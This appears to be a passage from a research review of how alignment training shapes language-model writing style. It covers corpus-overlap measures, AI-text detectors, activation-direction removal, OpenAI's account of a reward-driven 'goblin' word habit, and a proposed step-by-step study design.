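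The main risk is picking the most striking cases. If a phrase occurs in 3 of 1,000 answers, a researcher can make it look like a habit by quoting all three. Wu and colleagues collected 28 online discussions and reviews of chatbots, keeping both the favourable ones and the complaints. They warn that the collection still can't show how common a habit is, because nobody knows how many ordinary answers the same users received.

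Even a small number of cases can be informative if they are chosen at random. If 20 randomly chosen uses of a phrase are all out of place, the true share is very probably at least 86 per cent, because a lower share would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. This inference does not hold if a researcher picked the 20 uses by hand.

### Overlap with a human corpus

Anand and colleagues used the same kinds of material to study texts and activations. They took 500 openings of human texts in five genres and compared the original continuations with those written by base and aligned models. They kept only machine continuations within 20 per cent of the human continuation's length.

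Their first measure was how closely each text follows existing human writing. The reference corpus has about 600 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, forum posts, news and books, almost all from before 2023. For each word $i$ in a text of $N$ words, $\ell_i$ is the length in words of the longest run that starts there and occurs somewhere in the corpus. The overlap density is the average:

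$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i.$$

Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "the sea was calm and the sky was clear", and the text is "the sky was dark and the sea was calm". The runs that start at the text's nine words have lengths 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first run is "the sky was", and the zero is for "dark", which the corpus doesn't contain. The lengths add up to 18, so the overlap density is 18 / 9 = 2.0. An exact copy of the corpus sentence would score 5.0.

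The table also shows coverage, which is the percentage of words inside matching runs of ten or more words.

| Genre | Density, human | Density, base | Density, aligned | Coverage, human | Coverage, base | Coverage, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 | 64.7% | 37.5% | 23.7% |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 | 67.6% | 26.4% | 11.8% |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% |
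| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 | 51.7% | 12.6% | 8.0% |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 | 55.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |

In all five genres, human text overlaps most with the corpus, base-model text less, and aligned-model text least.

The human texts probably lead only because the corpus contains some of them. It includes, for example, the collection of papers behind the scientific abstracts and essays from the website that supplied the college essays. A 150-word text that appears in full in the corpus scores 75.5, so one such text in 100 is enough to raise the mean by about 0.7.

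Merrill and colleagues found the same problem in the Pile. Documents held back for testing matched the training data in runs of 29.9 tokens on average, because many had duplicates there. In human text written after the Pile's collection date, the average was only 4.7 tokens, below Pythia's 6.2, and only about 2 per cent of the 10-token runs occurred in the Pile. The two studies use different corpora and count different units, but the comparison suggests that new human writing might well overlap less with the corpus than base-model text does. As a simple safeguard, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a study of creativity in text, took fifteen 15-grams from the beginning, middle and end of a passage and checked that none occurred in the model's training data.

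The difference between the base and aligned models is more relevant here, and duplicates affect it less because both texts are machine-written. But a base model that had memorised a document could continue it word for word, and the base models received more of each original than the aligned models did. When Merrill and colleagues prompted Pythia with 100 tokens of a training document, its average run rose from 6.2 to 7.6 tokens while the median stayed the same, so a few memorised passages could account for part of the base models' higher overlap. In opinion pieces, where the corpus covers the source least directly, the two models differ by only 0.33 words.

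*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) reports the opposite effect. Its Creativity Index is lower when more of a text can be pieced together from snippets found on the web. RLHF lowered the index by 30.1 per cent on average, so by this measure aligned models overlap more with existing text. The effect was stronger for exact matches than for matches in meaning. Pythia's results would also lead one to expect more overlap, since lowering its temperature to 0.5 raised the average run to 14.2 tokens, and alignment training likewise concentrates probability on fewer tokens.

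The reference texts might explain the conflict. A corpus that ends in 2022 lacks most of the phrases that chatbots have since spread across the web, so aligned text would match it less than it would match newer pages. Memorised passages in the base models' continuations could also explain the conflict. Scoring the same texts against an older and a newer corpus, with the source documents removed from both, would test these explanations. Until that is done, corpus overlap is weak evidence that alignment training moves text away from human writing.

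The length of the n-grams also affects the result. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) found in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* that 2 to 3 per cent of the bigrams from small models trained on Wikipedia were new, compared with 6 per cent in human text. Among n-grams longer than six words, the models' were new more often than the human ones. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse for the larger Pythia model. New bigrams made up 8 per cent of its total and 5 per cent of the human total, while 93 per cent of its 10-grams were new, compared with 98 per cent of the human ones.

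Novelty is also separate from the variety measured in earlier comparisons. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could produce varied text by copying many different training sentences, or could write the same new sentence every time. Aligned models could therefore overlap less with human text and still repeat themselves more.

### What the detectors measure

Programs that detect machine writing gave a clearer result. Two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged 98.5 and 84.5 per cent of the aligned models' texts, but only 9.2 and 2.9 per cent of the base models'. Machines wrote both sets, so these detectors must respond mostly to something that distinguishes aligned text from base text, not to machine writing in general.

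A low score doesn't show that base-model text resembles human writing, because a detector trained mainly on chatbot output may not detect patterns typical of base models. Anand and colleagues also note that the most accurate detectors showed the largest differences between base and aligned text. This adds little independent support, because they measured accuracy by how well detectors told aligned text from human text. A detector that flags almost all aligned text will do well on that test and will also tend to show a large difference.

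### The assistant-style direction

To look for the difference in the activations, Anand and colleagues then computed a difference vector for each of 11 aligned models. They used activations recorded while the aligned and base models each wrote their own continuations, so the vector reflects both what each model wrote and any difference in how the two would process the same words.

When the researchers removed this single direction from the activations of the 11 aligned models, the detectable style became much weaker in most of them but barely changed in two, the final versions of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3. Removing random directions had little effect in the four models where they tried it. This is useful evidence that the style direction matters, but random directions are a weak control because removing one changes the activations very little. A stronger control would be to remove a direction that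 accounts for about as much of the activations as the style direction does but separates something else, such as news from fiction.

Every layer has its own difference vector, and the researchers kept the one whose removal most reduced Pangram's detection rate on a small set of texts. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates the result on that set, so they also tested the effect on other texts and with other detectors. The effect was usually smaller with the other detectors but still present, so it is unlikely to be only a quirk of Pangram.

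The selected layer is the one where this intervention affected Pangram most, which need not be where the style arises. Garbled writing might also lower a detector's score. Selecting with a different detector usually led to a different direction, so the detectors seem to respond to partly different features. For a study of style, it would be better to choose the layer using a measure that readers can inspect, such as how often phrases from a fixed list appear, and to keep the detectors for the final test.

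In Tulu 3, removing the direction clearly weakened the style after SFT, but outside news articles it did little after DPO or RLVR. Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces the most stable part of the style. But Pangram still flagged 99 per cent of the final model's texts before any intervention, so the later stages had not removed the style. They may instead have spread it over several directions, so that removing one was no longer enough.

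A comparison with Llama 3.1, which shares its base model with Tulu 3, supports the same conclusion. The style directions of the two aligned models promote words with similar meanings, and similarity scores between them are above 0.9. But removing the direction had a large effect in Llama and hardly any in the final Tulu model. As with the partisan direction in Llama, the presence of a direction does not establish how much it controls the text.

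### Reading what the intervention changed

A detector score doesn't show whether prose is plainer or broken, so the researchers read ten pairs of texts, each with one text written with the direction and one without. They chose the pairs to cover quality scores from 1 to 5. In a story about a family of clouds, the unmodified model wrote that the wind "whispered its secrets" and called the mother "a majestic cumulonimbus". Without the direction, the model wrote: "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it." An opinion piece about start-up finances lost a heading and a rhetorical question but kept its argument. An essay on Chinese values became ungrammatical, with phrases such as "that's change".

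These cases suggest that the direction carries ornate wording and layout along with some of the model's grammar. Including a failure makes the selection more credible. However, four of the five pairs printed at length come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The two texts in each pair are also separate random samples, so some of the differences would have appeared without any intervention. Several samples from each condition would show which differences recur.

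On a five-point scale, an AI judge rated the modified models' texts 0.76 points lower for fluency and 0.74 points lower for relevance than the unmodified aligned models' texts. These averages may slightly understate the damage, because the intervention barely changed the style of one of the five models tested, the final Olmo 3. A human check on 60 pairs found smaller losses, but the only rater was one of the researchers, though the labels were hidden.

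### The goblin inquiry

A case study can also start with one odd word and follow it back through training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its models' metaphors. *The One-Word Census* lists "goblin" among GPT-5's favourite words, and OpenAI's article gives a likely reason for the later increase.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, though the habit did not seem alarming at the time. Because the count covered the whole product, it was much better evidence than the first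 sightings. But OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the words may still have been rare. An increase from 1 to 2.75 uses per million, for example, is a rise of 175 per cent.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where the word occurred. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with that personality as without it:

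$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78.$$

This comparison narrowed the search but could not identify the cause, because the instructions asked for playful language and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI suspected that training had amplified the habit, so it examined the training records.

Investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. Comparing answers within a task removes most differences in topic. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

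That percentage gives the direction of the preference but not its size. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets either. If the percentage came from 16 of 21 datasets, for instance, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.03, assuming the datasets were independent. It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or the playful style around them. Replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and scoring them again would separate the two.

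The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the creatures also appeared without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the instructions, they would also roughly triple without them, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.3. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the rewarded setting to others. The parallel growth fits this conclusion well, but another change in training could also have raised both rates. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would test the conclusion directly.

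The company also describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made creature metaphors more common in the model's answers, some answers then became examples for SFT, and training on them made the metaphors more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, which supports the idea that the habit had spread beyond the instructions that first encouraged it.

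The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words. It flagged "frog" too, but most uses of that word were legitimate. A frequency list could have put "frog" next to "troll", and only the context distinguished them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigators found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. The published account doesn't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the changes, so it can't show how much of the habit the reward caused.

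The inquiry relied on counts and training records, and it reports no analysis of activations. Activations could help distinguish two ways the habit might have spread. Training may have made creature words more likely everywhere, or it may have made the model slightly nerdy everywhere, with more creature words as one result. In the second case, features linked to the Nerdy personality should be more active in ordinary answers, and other habits of that personality should have become more common.

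Researchers can run controlled versions of the case on smaller models. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) includes a goblin fine-tuning experiment with several system prompts, including one worded closely to OpenAI's Nerdy instructions, an empty prompt and one that forbids irrelevant talk of creatures. In such an experiment, the researcher chooses which prompt to train the model with and can then measure how far the habit carries over to the other prompts.

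### Pushing a model off its usual answer

An older approach is to edit the model's text. In 2022, janus altered parts of text-davinci-002's answers, and the model returned to its usual conclusion. Mohammadi (2024) tried something similar in *Creativity Has Left the Chat* with the aligned version of Llama 2 7B, using its base model for comparison.

Both models first continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times at a temperature of 1. Mohammadi compared the continuations by their words, giving rare words more weight. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the aligned one. In a two-dimensional map of the sentence embeddings, the base model's continuations were scattered and the aligned model's formed four groups.

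Mohammadi then took a typical answer from the aligned model, which began with Hopper's date and place of birth, and changed the start of the next statement from "She was" to "She was not". The model's first few tokens after the change had low probabilities. It soon fit the negation in, returned to one of its usual descriptions, and again generated high-probability tokens. Mohammadi compares these descriptions to attractors, states to which a system tends to return after a disturbance. The base model showed no similar attractors, even at low temperatures.

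The case illustrates the idea of a usual answer well, but it is only one example, with no figure for how often the model returned to that answer. The model could also recover easily from the disturbance. A sentence that starts "She was not" can continue with "only a mathematician but also a naval officer", which returns to the usual answer within a few words. A return to the main facts of someone's life is unsurprising anyway, since an interrupted person would do the same. The claim that the model can describe Hopper in only four ways is also too strong, because maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

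Unaligned models also return to high-probability text, as Yang and colleagues' experiment with random tokens showed. A return to the same wording would be a better sign of an attractor, and the anchor spans in the flow diagrams of Llama 2's answers would be suitable wording to test. A researcher could insert an unusual but true sentence into many answers from both models, choosing sentences that are about equally improbable under each model, and count how many answers still reach their usual spans. If 60 of 100 answers contain a span without the insertion, finding it in 55 of 100 answers with the insertion would mean that the model nearly always returns to it, while finding it in only 5 would mean that the insertion usually prevents the return.

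Such a test also needs many prompts. In another of Mohammadi's experiments, the aligned model generated 100 customers, all aged between 28 and 35 and nearly all women, while the base model's customers ranged from under 10 to almost 70 and were mostly men. Mohammadi warns that small changes to the prompt can shift these distributions. The narrow age range may well recur with other wordings, but the skew toward women could be specific to this prompt.

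### From count to reading to intervention

A study could combine these methods in the following order. The numbers are invented.

1. **Count.** On half of the prompts, compare phrase rates in the base and aligned models and select a few phrases that became much more frequent. Suppose that "a quiet hum" occurs in 120 of 1,000 stories by the aligned model and 4 of 1,000 by the base model.

2. **Choose the cases by a rule.** Draw 20 of the 120 stories at random and add all four from the base model. Fix the rule before reading any of them. For a property that comes in degrees, *Death of the Novel(ty)* offers a good model. The study sorted 50 passages into five bands by how novel expert writers had judged them to be, then drew one passage at random from each band.

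3. **Read without labels.** Two readers who don't know which model wrote a story judge whether the phrase fits the scene. If 15 of the 20 stories are set on spaceships, the prompts may explain the hum. If 15 are set in meadows, it is probably a tic. The readers should report how often they disagreed.

4. **Look for the source.** Find the first training stage at which the phrase becomes common, then search that stage's examples and compare the rewards for answers with and without it. If the training records are private, this step may have to stop at the released checkpoints.

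5. **Intervene.** Change the suspected cause and nothing else. If the SFT data contain 300 stories with a quiet hum, train one model without those stories and another without 300 random ones, and repeat both runs with several seeds. For a suspected direction in the activations, remove it and compare the effect with that of removing an unrelated direction of similar strength. Measure the phrase on the unused half of the prompts, together with the quality of the stories.

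6. **Report the cases that did not fit.** Give the number of texts read, the rule for choosing them, the failures, the sampling settings, and the exact model version with the date of use. A model's name is not enough. On 25 September 2026, as Wu and colleagues record, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version that repeats itself less and kept the same name. An example collected the day before and a count made the day after would describe two different models.
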